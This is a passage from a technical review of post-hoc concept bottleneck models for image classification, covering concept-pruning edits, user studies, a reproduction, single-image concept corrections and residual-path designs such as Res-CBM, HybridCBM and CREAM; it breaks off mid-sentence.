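Accuracy on one class also rises if the edit makes the model predict that class more often across all images. This is a particular concern with rescaling, and the results for the ten scenarios don't include the other classes. Fine-tuning isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy. In the scenario where tables first appeared with books and then with dogs, prune-and-normalise beat fine-tuning by 6 points in the PCBM and 8 in the hybrid.

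### Edits chosen by people

People repairing a model often don't know which cue it has learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to choose the concepts to prune. Each worked through nine MetaShift scenarios, for 270 editing sessions in total. The models had a CLIP ResNet50 backbone and used text concepts from ConceptNet.

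For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. The researchers asked them to remove concepts that might hurt the model outside its training data. The volunteers did not learn what the spurious cue was or how accurate the models were until they had finished. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds.

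The researchers compared these choices with removing the same number of concepts at random, and with a greedy search that removed, at each step, the concept whose loss most improved test accuracy.

| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | User pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM accuracy | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM gain | | −0.016 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.204 |
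| PCBM-h accuracy | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |
| PCBM-h gain | | −0.020 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.224 |

All 30 volunteers improved the model on average across scenarios, and 8 improved it in every scenario. Random pruning made it slightly worse, so the improvement came from choosing sensible concepts, not just from having fewer. The gains varied by scenario. User pruning raised accuracy by about 27 points in both models for keyboards that appeared with cats in training, but for paintings that appeared with lamps it added 2.7 points to the PCBM and nothing to the hybrid.

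These accuracies also cover only the affected class, but here the researchers report accuracy over all five classes too. Averaged over the nine scenarios, user pruning raised the plain PCBM's overall accuracy from 0.803 to 0.822, or 1.9 points. A 9.9-point gain in the affected class alone would raise it by 2.0 points, so the other four classes lost almost no accuracy on average.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the affected class by 20 points, but overall accuracy fell slightly, to 0.799. Pruning was therefore the better repair in terms of overall accuracy.

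The hybrid's disadvantage was 3.5 points in the experiment with known cues and 0.6 points in the user study. One likely reason is that the residual predictor had less effect in the user study. Before any edits, adding it changed accuracy on the affected class by an average of 2.7 points in the user study and 9.4 points in the experiment with known cues. In three of the nine user-study scenarios, the plain and hybrid models had the same accuracy. If their class scores were also similar, which equal accuracy does not guarantee, the same edit would have had similar effects on both.

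The text concepts may explain why the residual predictor had less to correct, since they had also narrowed the gap between the PCBM and the linear probe on CIFAR-100.

The volunteers also removed more than one concept. A cue such as a dog can influence several text concepts, including "canine" and "animal", so pruning a few of them removes more of the cue's influence than pruning one. This could help explain why the edits worked well in both models, but not why they worked equally well. The two experiments also used different backbones, so the data can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the embedding.

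Chance could also explain the difference between the experiments. The disadvantages differ by 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. Running both kinds of edit on the same backbone with each concept bank would show whether the bank matters.

### The reproduction

Midavaine and colleagues tested the claims that PCBMs preserve the original model's performance, don't need labelled concept datasets, and allow global editing. The published abstract reports that the first two claims generally held and that the editing claim did not.

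dgcnz's *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the code repository for Midavaine and colleagues' reproduction, sets up the first editing experiment with six MetaShift scenarios and CLIP's ResNet50. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ten scenarios and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Midavaine and colleagues also ran their own user study, in which participants took about 37 seconds to prune each model.

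| Experiment, plain PCBM | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue, pruned | 0.8637 | 0.8639 |
| Known cue, pruned and normalised | 0.8637 | 0.8638 |
| User study, user pruning | 0.822 | 0.733 |
| User study, random pruning | 0.822 | 0.741 |
| User study, greedy pruning | 0.822 | 0.747 |

In the experiment with known cues, the edits had almost no net effect, raising accuracy by 0.0002, or one image in 5,000. The unedited model was already right 86 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in the original experiment, so it had less to gain. The stronger backbone may have relied less on the companions, in which case the pruned weights may have been close to zero.

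A difference in averaging alone could not explain the smaller gain in the reproduction. If the 0.8637 covers all five classes and the original accuracies cover only one, the original gain of 0.093 would shrink to about 0.019 when averaged over all five. That is still nearly 100 times the gain in the reproduction.

The user study results are harder to explain, because every kind of pruning lowered accuracy. The participants' pruning did slightly worse than random pruning. Greedy pruning picks concepts by their effect on accuracy, yet it also lost 7.5 points, compared with a gain of 12 in the original study.

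The results may differ because the two teams edited the weights differently. Pruning a positive weight lowers the class score on every image where the concept score is positive, and CLIP's projections onto text concepts are usually positive even when the text doesn't match the image. If the scores were positive here, pruning without rescaling could only lower accuracy on the affected class, whichever concepts people removed. That would explain the losses in the reproduction, and the gains in the original study would have required rescaling. This remains a guess, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the volunteers' edits only as pruning. Rerunning the greedy search with and without rescaling could test it without volunteers.

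The original paper also describes its set-up inconsistently, so a reproduction could differ from it. For the experiment with known cues, the main text describes a ResNet50 and the appendix a ResNet18. The appendix gives 50 training images per class in one place and 100 in another, with a different penalty strength each time. Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among the problems they met. European privacy law prevents them from publishing their own participants' data, so outsiders can't check which concepts those people removed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues link to the reproduction from their own code page and call it very detailed.

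Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found further evidence that removing concepts can do harm. They asked six people to remove spurious concepts, for all classes at once, from plain PCBMs built on a larger CLIP model. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as water birds photographed against land, fell from 84.5 to 73.9 percent on MetaShift and from 25.8 to 13.9 percent on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Results varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of about 15 points.

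Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removing a shortcut concept reduces accuracy most in models with few concepts. Their models had roughly 10 to 30, and training had favoured the dominant shortcut over the concepts that describe the birds. The remaining weights were not trained to classify the images without that shortcut. A hybrid might lose less accuracy after the same edit because its residual predictor can still use bird features from the embedding, but it can also still use the background.

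### What a complete edit would need to change

If the aim is a "table" score that stays the same when the embedding moves along the dog's concept vector, the edit must cover the residual weights too. In the notation used earlier, a hybrid's total weights are *M = WA + R*. Let *m* be the row of *M* for "table" and *c* the concept vector for "dog". The new total should be

**m − [(m · c) / (length of c)²] × c**

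This removes the part of *m* that points along *c* and keeps the rest. It requires no images. One can implement it by pruning the concept and then adjusting only the residual weights until the total is right, which keeps the remaining concept weights readable.

Removing the direction from the residual weights alone isn't enough, because concept vectors overlap. In the earlier example for "rose", the vectors were (1, 0) for "red" and (0.6, 0.8) for "flower", with concept weights of 1 and 0.5 and residual weights of (−0.3, 0.6). Pruning "red" leaves a total of (0, 1), which no longer depends on the red direction. Also removing that direction from the residual weights changes them to (0, 0.6) and the total to (0.3, 1). This brings back some of the red, because the residual predictor's −0.3 had been cancelling the 0.3 that "flower" adds in the red direction.

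A dog can also favour "table" by lowering the scores of the other classes. Suppose the total effect of "dog" is 2 for "table" and −0.5 for each of the other four classes. If an edit sets the 2 to zero, a dog still gives "table" an advantage of 0.5 over each of the others. The prediction is independent of the dog direction only if the effect is the same for every class, and zero is the simplest choice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the weights for only one class in their experiments.

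Even this edit leaves correlated directions in place. In the two-feature example, removing the f₁ direction turns all four hybrids into the same model, with total weights of (0, 1). Its output is f₂, which still has a correlation of 0.5 with f₁ in the training data. If f₂ stands for table legs, the edited model is what the user wanted, but if it stands for a dog's leash, the model still relies on dogs indirectly. The weights and the correlation are the same in both cases, so a person has to decide which one applies and, if f₂ is the leash, name it for removal too.

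A stricter rule could require the output to be uncorrelated with f₁ on the training data. If the weight on f₂ stays at 1, the weight on f₁ must then be −0.5, since f₂ − 0.5f₁ is uncorrelated with f₁. Pruning the unpenalised hybrid leaves exactly these weights, so the apparent overshoot is the correct edit by this rule. But once dogs and tables no longer appear together, a dog in the image will still lower the model's score for "table". Zero weight and zero correlation are different goals whenever a feature worth keeping is correlated with the cue. Zero weight is the better goal for MetaShift, where the test images break the old association.

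Any edit along a concept vector also depends on the vector pointing in the right direction. Koh and colleagues warned that finding a combination of neurons that predicts a concept doesn't show how to change only what the network represents about that concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that the vector can also be wrong for the task if the images used to learn it differ too much from the task's images. If the vector's cosine similarity with the true direction were 0.5, removing it would leave 87 percent of the true direction's length.

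Someone who still has the training images can instead try to make the cue useless during retraining, but ordinary retraining won't do this. When Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts from a bird classifier and refitted its linear layer on the same data, the new layer used "water" in place of concepts such as "harbor" and "lake", and "bamboo" in place of "forest" and "tree". A refitted residual predictor brings back a pruned cue in the same way, except that its replacements are not named concepts.

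Their alternative gives more weight to images that break the association. They shuffle the class labels in a copy of the data and train a classifier to distinguish the shuffled pairs of concept scores and labels from the real ones. If the classifier gives an image's pair a probability *p* of being shuffled, the image gets the weight *p*/(1 − *p*). An image of a water bird on land gets a larger weight because its pair looks more like a shuffled one.

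This reweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8 to 55.6 percent, while ordinary retraining reached 33.2 percent. Enouen and Galhotra's full method, which also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images, reached 51.9 percent on Waterbirds and 89.3 percent on MetaShift. The Waterbirds results again varied by about 15 points between sessions. They didn't test hybrids, but the same weights could be used to refit a residual predictor, which would then be less likely to relearn the cue.

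Another option is to change the network that feeds both predictors. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, make small changes to specific feature extractors inside a classifier. In the example that Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite, the edited network treats a snowy road as a road. In a hybrid, such a change would affect both the concept part and the residual predictor, so a cue could not be removed from one and remain in the other. But the edit replaces one learned representation with another instead of setting a named weight to zero, so a user can't read its effect from the concept weights. The backbone would also no longer be frozen. Every concept vector and both predictors were fitted to the old embeddings, so they would need checking after the change.

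## Correcting a concept on a single image

Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention single-image corrections only to contrast them with the global edits they tested. Koh and colleagues had argued earlier that post-hoc methods don't allow straightforward corrections. It is unclear what number a user of a PCBM should enter for the corrected concept, and in a hybrid the correction also doesn't change the residual predictor's output.

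### Choosing the number to insert

In many concept bottlenecks each concept has a probability, so a user who sees irregular streaks can set "streaks" to 1. A PCBM has signed projections instead, with no natural value for "present". The choice matters because

**change in class score = concept weight × (inserted score − old score)**

If the concept's weight is 2 and its old score is −0.2, changing that score to 0.4 raises the class score by 1.2, while changing it to 0.9 raises the class score by 2.2.

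*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules for choosing the number to insert. One rule, which the paper credits to Koh and colleagues, uses percentiles of the model's predicted values for the concept on the training images, inserting the 95th for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This rule would work for a PCBM without concept labels, but it fails for rare concepts. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so if thorns appear only in photographs of roses, at most 1 percent of images show them. The 95th percentile then belongs to an image without thorns, even if the scores rank every image correctly. A user who confirmed the thorns on a rose could therefore lower a score that was already right.

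Of two other rules, one sets the concept's probability to almost exactly 0 or 1, and the other sets it to 0.05 or 0.95. Using either in a PCBM would require fitting a curve that turns scores into probabilities, which takes labelled images from the task. The concept's score could also be set to the average score of its own example images, but those images may differ from the task's, and concepts learned from text have no example images.

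Hoffmann and colleagues found no rule that was best for every model. In one of their bird classifiers, the average accuracy over a series of corrections ranged from 78 to 88 percent, depending on the rule.

### Why the residual predictor doesn't respond

Correcting a concept doesn't change the embedding, so the residual predictor's output stays the same. The correction therefore changes the class score by the same amount in the hybrid as in the plain PCBM, although the change required to alter the prediction differs between the two models.

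In the two-feature example, the target is f₁ + f₂ and only f₁ is a listed concept. Suppose that on one image the backbone's value for f₁ is too low by 1, while f₂ is right. All four hybrids have a total weight of 1 on f₁, so their outputs are also too low by 1. If the concept part was fitted without a penalty, correcting the f₁ score raises the output by 1.5, making it 0.5 too high. With the lasso penalty, the correction adds only 0.6, so the output is still 0.4 too low. Only the hybrid with a concept weight of 1 gives the right output after the correction. In the plain PCBM, 1.5 is the appropriate amount because f₁ also stands in for f₂.

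The residual predictor may even have compensated for the mistake already, since it learns from the concept part's errors on the training images. Suppose the "streaks" score is always 0.5 too low on blurred photographs, the concept weight is 1, and the embedding encodes blur. The residual predictor can then learn to add 0.5 on blurred photographs. If a dermatologist corrects the score on one of them, the correction adds the missing 0.5 a second time.

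### Measuring whether corrections help

Laguna and colleagues define a model's intervenability as the average amount by which corrections reduce its prediction loss:

**intervenability = average of [loss before the correction − loss after it]**

The average runs over images and over the possible corrections, such as random subsets of concepts set to their true values. A positive value means corrections help.

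Suppose the checklist model from the first section misses the streaks on a malignant lesion that has a veil and streaks. Correcting them raises the malignant score from −0.5 to 0.5 and lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.97 to 0.47, a drop of 0.5. If a residual predictor adds 1.0 to the malignant score, the same correction raises it from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.20, a drop of only 0.27. The correction moves the score equally far in both models, but it lowers the loss less in the hybrid because the hybrid was already closer to the right answer.

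Low intervenability is not always a fault. Laguna and colleagues point out that true concept values can't add much to a model whose embedding already captures the concepts almost perfectly, and that a model need not respond to concepts that don't help with its task.

### Editing the embedding instead

An ordinary network has no concept scores to overwrite. Laguna and colleagues found a way to correct it anyway, by changing the embedding:

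1. Train a probe to predict the concepts from the embedding, using a small set of images with concept labels.
2. Search for a new embedding *z′* that is close to the original *z* but from which the probe predicts the user's concept values.
3. Run the rest of the network on *z′*.

The search minimises

**λ × concept loss(probe(z′), user's values) + distance(z, z′)**

For concepts the user hasn't corrected, the "user's values" are the probe's original predictions, so the search tends to preserve them. A larger λ makes the probe's output match the user's values more closely but also changes the embedding more.

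This kind of edit would also change the input to the residual predictor of a PCBM-h, because everything after the embedding receives *z′*. In the two-feature example, raising f₁ by 1 in the embedding raises the output by 1 in all four hybrids.

The "rose" example shows the difference when concept vectors overlap. An image with embedding (2, 0) scores 2 for "red" and 1.2 for "flower", the concept weights are 1 and 0.5, and the residual weights are (−0.3, 0.6). Suppose a user wants the "flower" score to be 2.2. Overwriting it raises the "rose" score by 0.5. The only embedding that gives 2.2 for "flower" and still gives 2 for "red" is (2, 1.25), and it raises the "rose" score by 1.25. The concept part accounts for 0.5 of that and the residual predictor for 0.75. (Laguna and colleagues' search would usually stop short of an exact match.)

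Laguna and colleagues warn that edits are likely to be spurious, and may do harm, unless the embedding is correlated with the concepts and the probe predicts them accurately. Their linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.991 for attributes of animals and 0.743 for findings on chest x-rays. Editing the embedding improved the original network's predictions on the animals but not on the x-rays. Probe accuracy can't fully explain this difference, because edits also helped on synthetic data where the probe's AUROC was only 0.716. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the x-ray network may not have relied much on the listed findings.

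The edited embedding may also not resemble any that a real image would produce. When Laguna and colleagues plotted embeddings of the synthetic data along their two main directions of variation, the edited ones mostly stayed among the originals at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside them at λ = 0.4. Their main experiments used λ = 0.8, and corrections worked better as λ rose, so the most effective edits were probably also the least realistic. The later layers of the network were not trained on such embeddings, so sensible outputs aren't guaranteed.

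Fine-tuning for intervenability addresses this by training the later layers on edited embeddings. At each step, the procedure sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, finds *z′*, and adjusts the later layers to predict the correct class from *z′*. The backbone and the probe stay fixed, so other tasks can still use the original embeddings.

### Results for post-hoc models and hybrids

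Laguna and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets. The synthetic dataset has 50,000 examples and 30 concepts, and in one version 90 additional, hidden concepts also affect the class. Animals with Attributes 2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with 85 attributes. In two chest x-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the model predicts whether the radiologist's report contains any finding, and the concepts are 13 labels such as "fracture" and "pneumonia". The other datasets were CUB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

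The experiments compared the original network with a jointly trained concept bottleneck, a post-hoc one, and three fine-tuned versions of the network. The first version was fine-tuned for intervenability, the second was trained to predict the concepts as a second task, and the third had concept values appended to its embedding. The first worked better than the other two. The table shows how performance changed as more true concept values were supplied.

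| Data | Original network, edited embedding | Plain post-hoc model | Network fine-tuned for intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, sufficient concepts | Improved | Improved | Improved about as much as the joint bottleneck |
| Synthetic, hidden concepts | Improved | Got worse | Improved more than the original network |
| Animals | Improved | Improved | Improved, and beat the joint bottleneck |
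| Chest x-rays | Did not improve | Improved slightly, stayed the same or got worse | Improved, and beat the joint bottleneck |

Fine-tuning also needed few labels. On the synthetic data with sufficient concepts, corrections were still effective after fine-tuning with only 50 examples, or 0.5 percent of the original validation set. Corrections to the post-hoc model became much less effective when it had fewer labels to learn from.

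Unlike the PCBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, their post-hoc model learns its concepts from labelled examples of the task itself and outputs probabilities, so choosing a number to insert is largely no longer a problem. It still responded badly to corrections on the x-rays and when concepts were hidden.

Laguna and colleagues also corrected concepts in their hybrid, whose residual predictor had improved average performance only slightly. As they corrected more concepts, the hybrid's performance rose no more steeply than the plain post-hoc model's. They plotted these results but gave no table of values. They say they picked datasets on which the plain model responded poorly to corrections, but elsewhere describe it as responding well on the animal dataset.

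The plain model also responds poorly to correction, and it has no residual predictor, so the predictor can't be the original cause. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage, the same problem that made one of Parisini and colleagues' models do much worse after full correction.

The test also doesn't show how a residual predictor affects corrections when it contributes a lot, because here it had little to add. Without corrections, the plain post-hoc model already matched the original network's AUROC on the animals (0.996) and slightly exceeded it on MIMIC-CXR (0.801 against 0.789). Repeating the test on CIFAR-100 would be more informative, because the residual predictor raises accuracy by 16 points there and could interfere more with corrections.

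### Spreading a correction to related concepts

A bird's breast colour usually matches the colour of its underparts, so someone who corrects one will often need to correct the other. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) handles this by training a model to predict how the concepts vary together. Hoffmann and colleagues get a similar effect without retraining. They freeze a concept bottleneck already trained with concept labels and add a small module that supplies the covariances between concepts. They do not start from a black box or use a residual predictor.

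Each concept has a logit, whose predicted value serves as the mean of a normal distribution. After a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

**new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of corrected concept) × (inserted logit − old logit)**

In an invented example, the logits for "yellow breast" and "yellow underparts" are −1 and −0.5, both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. A user confirms the yellow breast, and the model sets that logit to 2.94, a probability of 95 percent. The logit for "yellow underparts" rises by 0.8 × 3.94, to 2.66, so its probability rises from 38 to 93 percent.

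Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method only on the bird dataset. The correction columns give the normalised area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy as the number of corrected concepts rises from none to all.

| Model | Accuracy, no corrections | Area, least certain concepts first | Area, random order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.893 | 120 minutes |
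| Stochastic model trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.909 | 136 minutes |
| Post-hoc stochastic model | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc stochastic model trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.885 | 235 minutes |

The order of the corrections mattered more than the covariances. Correcting the least certain concepts first raised the ordinary bottleneck's area by 0.062, and adding covariances raised it by another 0.013. Even ordering the corrections this way would require extra calibration in a PCBM, because a score of zero doesn't mean "uncertain". The post-hoc model improved more slowly over the first few corrections than the model trained from scratch, which matters because users will rarely correct many concepts. When concepts were corrected in random order, the version trained with corrections did worse than the ordinary bottleneck, although the paper's text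 describes it as better.

These areas are high partly because the bird dataset gives all images of a species the same concept labels. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier using the true values of all 112 concepts identifies every species correctly. Correcting every concept on this dataset therefore effectively gives the model the species label.

In a PCBM-h, spreading a correction among the concepts would still leave the residual predictor's output unchanged, but one could treat that output as another correlated variable and update it too. In the two-feature example, each unit added to f₁ would then change the final output by 1.5 in all four hybrids, whereas editing the embedding changes it by 1. A change of 1 is right if the backbone misjudged only f₁, and 1.5 is right if a mistake in f₁ tends to come with a mistake half as large in f₂. Which value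 is right therefore depends on how the backbone's errors are correlated, which may differ from how the features are correlated.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the idea of updating the residual to a network that learns concepts and residual together. On a version of the bird dataset with only 22 concepts, accuracy rose from 68 percent to more than 90 percent when the researchers corrected all of them. A linear classifier using the true values of the same 22 concepts reached 85 percent, so the residual still helped after the corrections.

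That result required an extra training loss that penalizes wrong predictions made after all concepts have been corrected. Without this loss, corrections still helped when the model had 20 residual variables, but with 500 they barely changed accuracy. Both versions update the residual after a correction, so updating it is not enough to keep a large residual from dominating the prediction. The paper notes that correcting a concept changes the residual little when the model predicts little covariance between them for that image, even if the two vary together across images.

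The residual predictor of a PCBM-h is also large, with 512 inputs in the bird model, and it trains without such a loss. But the concept part trains first, so it may keep more influence than the concepts in a jointly trained model.

### Corrections on unusual images

Corrections should be most valuable when an image is unlike the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still interpret. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that side channels can make corrections less effective on such images. After every concept was corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy bird photographs as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything the class predictor receives. A concept embedding model, which passes extra information along with each concept, remained significantly less accurate on the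 noisy photographs even after full correction.

They call this leakage poisoning and include post-hoc models with a residual among the designs that let such information through. After a user corrects all the concepts in a PCBM-h, the concept part no longer depends on the image, but the residual predictor still adds scores it computes from the noisy embedding. Because the residual predictor is linear, those scores can become arbitrarily large as the embedding moves away from the training data.

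Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that, after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate on any input, however unusual, as the best possible predictor given only the corrected concepts. A PCBM-h can't guarantee this while its residual predictor is active. Switching the residual predictor off for an unusual image would restore the plain PCBM for that prediction, but it would also remove any useful information that the concepts don't cover.

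## Other designs that add, name or limit a residual

Several later designs keep an extra path to the prediction but try to make it readable or less influential. Res-CBM, from *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, 2024), fills gaps in the concept list with learned vectors and then converts them into named concepts. HybridCBM, from *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu), uses a language model to write the names. Debot and Marra penalise the use of a side channel, while CREAM, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), switches off its side channel at random during training. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* updates the residual when a user corrects a concept. PCBM-ReD, from *Concepts from Representations*, has no extra path and is designed to express the whole embedding through concepts.

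| Design | What the extra path sees | When it is fitted | Can its content be named? | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM-h | Full embedding | After the concept part | No | Accuracy, global edits |
| Res-CBM | Embedding, through learned vectors | After a first concept bank exists | Yes, from a candidate list | Accuracy, concept efficiency |
| HybridCBM | Embedding, through learned vectors | Together with the concept weights | Yes, by a language model | Accuracy, quality of names |
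| SIS regularisation | Depends on the model | Together with the class predictor | No | Accuracy, SIS, corrections |
| CREAM | A reserved part of the embedding | Together with the concepts | No, but it has one output per class | Accuracy, corrections, leakage |
| Residual stochastic model | Image features | Together with the concepts | No | Accuracy, corrections |
| PCBM-ReD | No extra path | – | It discards the remainder | Accuracy, human ratings |

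Only PCBM-h has global edits among its main tests.

### Turning the residual into named concepts

Res-CBM can start from any existing concept bank. It adds trainable vectors to the bank, and each vector gives every image one more score. Training shapes the vectors to supply what the bank lacks and pulls them towards candidate concepts from ConceptNet. A discovery step then converts the vectors into those candidates. The original concept weights can also change during this step, whereas PCBM-h keeps its concept weights fixed. In Res-CBM, the learning rate for the original weights starts at 0.001, a tenth of the rate for the new ones (Shang, 2024).

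Converting a learned vector into a named concept can lose information. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, training finds the useful vector (0.8, 0.6), and the closest candidate is "petals" at (1, 0). An image with embedding (1, 2) scores 2 on the learned vector but 1 on "petals". If the model switches to the "petals" vector, the name is as reliable as any other in the bank, but the model loses the information in the second number. If it keeps the learned vector and labels it "petals", it loses no accuracy, but 1.2 of the 2 points come from something other than petals.

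Res-CBM allows the loss of information, and Liu and colleagues object that it can never learn a concept outside its candidate list. Shang reports accuracy comparable to black-box models on multiple datasets, but in a later comparison in *Concepts from Representations*, over 11 datasets with a larger CLIP model, Res-CBM averaged 83.4 percent and a linear probe 87.4 percent. The gap was under 1 point on ImageNet, 7 points on skin lesions and 9 on aircraft models. ConceptNet's everyday facts probably don't include the details that distinguish one airliner from another.

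HybridCBM keeps its learned vectors and labels them afterwards. Half of its bank is static, made of text embeddings of phrases that GPT-3.5 wrote about each class. The other half consists of learned vectors, an equal number for each class. CLIP stays frozen while the learned vectors and the class weights train together. Besides the classification loss, training uses three others:

- one pulls each vector towards images of its class and towards the class name, and away from other classes;
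- one pushes the learned vectors apart from each other and from the static concepts;
- one makes the learned vectors as a group resemble the static ones.

A separate language model, trained on about 1.7 million phrases to reverse CLIP's text encoder, then turns each learned vector into words. For one photograph of a Laysan albatross in flight, the top learned concepts included "black and white striped body" and "lays 4-6 white eggs", although the eggs could not be seen in the photograph.

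The table compares the accuracy of the named designs with that of PCBM-h. All models use the ResNet50 version of CLIP. The PCBM-ReD figures come from *Concepts from Representations*, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues, who took the Res-CBM results from earlier work.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| PCBM | 84.5% | 56.0% |
| PCBM-h | 87.6% | 69.9% |
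| Res-CBM | 88.0% | 67.9% |
| HybridCBM | 88.0% | 68.4% |
| HybridCBM, image captions instead of learned vectors | 81.8% | 60.7% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues call HybridCBM state of the art on both datasets, but PCBM-h, which they don't count as interpretable, is 1.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. HybridCBM has a clearer advantage over the linear probe when labels are scarce. With one training image per class, it averaged 58.6 percent accuracy over 11 datasets, against 52.3 percent for the probe. The text descriptions and class names probably supply information missing from the few images.

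Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the learned vectors have usable names. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the top five concepts for a bird photograph had any relationship to it. When they trained the vectors for classification alone, GPT-4o accepted about 0.05 percent of the learned concepts. Adding all three extra losses raised this to 46.2 percent, while accuracy barely changed, from 84.60 to 84.54 percent. Even among the static concepts, which are text from the start, GPT-4o accepted only 48.5 percent and saw no connection between the rest and the image.

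The learned vectors are also suspiciously close to the class names. Their average cosine similarity to their own class name was 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the static concepts. This follows from the first extra loss, which decreases as that similarity increases. A vector that mostly means "Laysan albatross" helps the classifier recognise the bird but doesn't explain how the classifier did so.

The static, written concepts were unnecessary for accuracy. With ten concepts per class, average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 84.3 percent with only static concepts to 87.1 percent with only learned vectors, the same as the linear probe. If the rows of *E* are the learned vectors and *V* holds their class weights, they add *VE f(x)* to the class scores, so *VE* acts as the residual weights *R* do in PCBM-h. In a bank with five learned vectors for each of 200 bird species, *E* has 1,000 rows,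 more than the 768 entries in an embedding from the larger CLIP model. If those rows span the whole embedding space, *VE* can equal any *R*, and the learned vectors could offset any static concept weights, just as an unnamed residual predictor can.

A stricter test of the names would replace each learned vector with its name's embedding from CLIP's text encoder and measure accuracy again. Any loss would show how much the vector carried beyond its name. The closest result in the table is the caption version, which replaces the learned vectors with captions of sampled training images and lost 7.7 points on CIFAR-100. But those captions describe images, not the learned vectors, so the loss doesn't measure how much the names leave out.

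### Penalising the side channel

SIS regularisation makes the training objective depend on the difference between the full model and its bottleneck mode, in which the side channel has the same value for every input. Debot and Marra minimise

**class loss + α × concept loss + β × divergence(full model, bottleneck mode)**

The divergence compares the two modes' predicted probabilities because the Sidechannel Independence Score counts matching predictions and has no useful gradient. During this training, the model also learns the constant that replaces the side channel, which takes less computation than averaging over the training images.

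The two-feature problem shows what such a penalty does to the split. The target is f₁ + f₂ and only f₁ is a listed concept. Take half the mean squared error as the loss, and β/2 times the average squared residual output as the penalty. The best solution has a concept weight of 1.5 and residual weights of

**(−0.5, 1) / (1 + β)**

The result is the same whether the concept part trains first, without a penalty of its own, or together with the residual. Penalising the residual's output thus removes the ambiguity that made the concept weight depend on fitting order, and it gives f₁ the same weight as post-hoc orthogonalisation does. (The tiny penalty on residual *weights* in the earlier joint fit gave a concept weight of 1.)

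However, the penalty shrinks new and duplicated information alike. With β = 1, the residual weights are (−0.25, 0.5). The weight that offsets f₁ has halved, but so has the weight on f₂, which no concept supplies. The residual is smaller but what remains in it is still unnamed, and the model now explains 94 percent of the variance instead of 100.

On classification tasks, the penalty's effect varies from image to image. Suppose the concept part is fixed and gives a malignant lesion a probability *p* of malignancy, and the residual predictor can set the final probability *q* freely for each image. With total variation as the divergence, which for two classes is the difference between *q* and *p*, the loss for this lesion is −ln *q* + β(*q* − *p*). It is lowest at *q* = 1/β if that lies between *p* and 1. With β = 1.25, lesions at 20 and 62 percent would both rise to 80 percent. With β = 2,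 the lesion at 20 percent would rise only to 50 percent, and the one at 62 percent would stay there because raising *q* would increase the penalty more than it reduced −ln *q*. A real residual predictor shares its weights across images, so it can only approximate this.

In the experiments, the penalty worked best when the concepts were sufficient and the class predictor could combine them non-linearly. On CelebA, where the concepts were insufficient, models that used the side channel less were generally less accurate, although the linear residual model lost only 0.2 points in the pair that Debot and Marra inspected. The Concept Memory Reasoner, which uses its side channel to choose one rule from a learned list, did poorly on MNIST-Addition without that choice. They found that this failure had more to do with the class predictor than with the penalty, and the model reached near-perfect accuracy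 and SIS after they added rules from a decision tree.

Corrections also raised accuracy more when the penalty was stronger. Debot and Marra tested this by taking the most accurate version of each model, retraining it with different values of β, and correcting concepts in random order. They add that a model can respond well to corrections even if it makes substantial use of the side channel.

Making a side channel's output readable doesn't solve the problem either. The Deep Concept Reasoner's side channel writes a logical rule for each image. Suppose all five concepts are present and the rule requires all five. Debot and Marra point out that nobody can tell why the network produced this rule instead of a shorter one with the same answer, or one that is always true and ignores the concepts. A named vector in HybridCBM has the same problem if its name covers only part of what the vector responds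 to.

### Switching the side channel off at random

CREAM starts by fine-tuning a backbone for a few epochs and then freezing it. A trainable linear layer splits the embedding into one part for the concepts and another for the side channel. The designer supplies a graph of permitted connections, for example that "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". The side channel adds one number per class. During training, CREAM drops the entire side channel with probability *p*, so the average loss is

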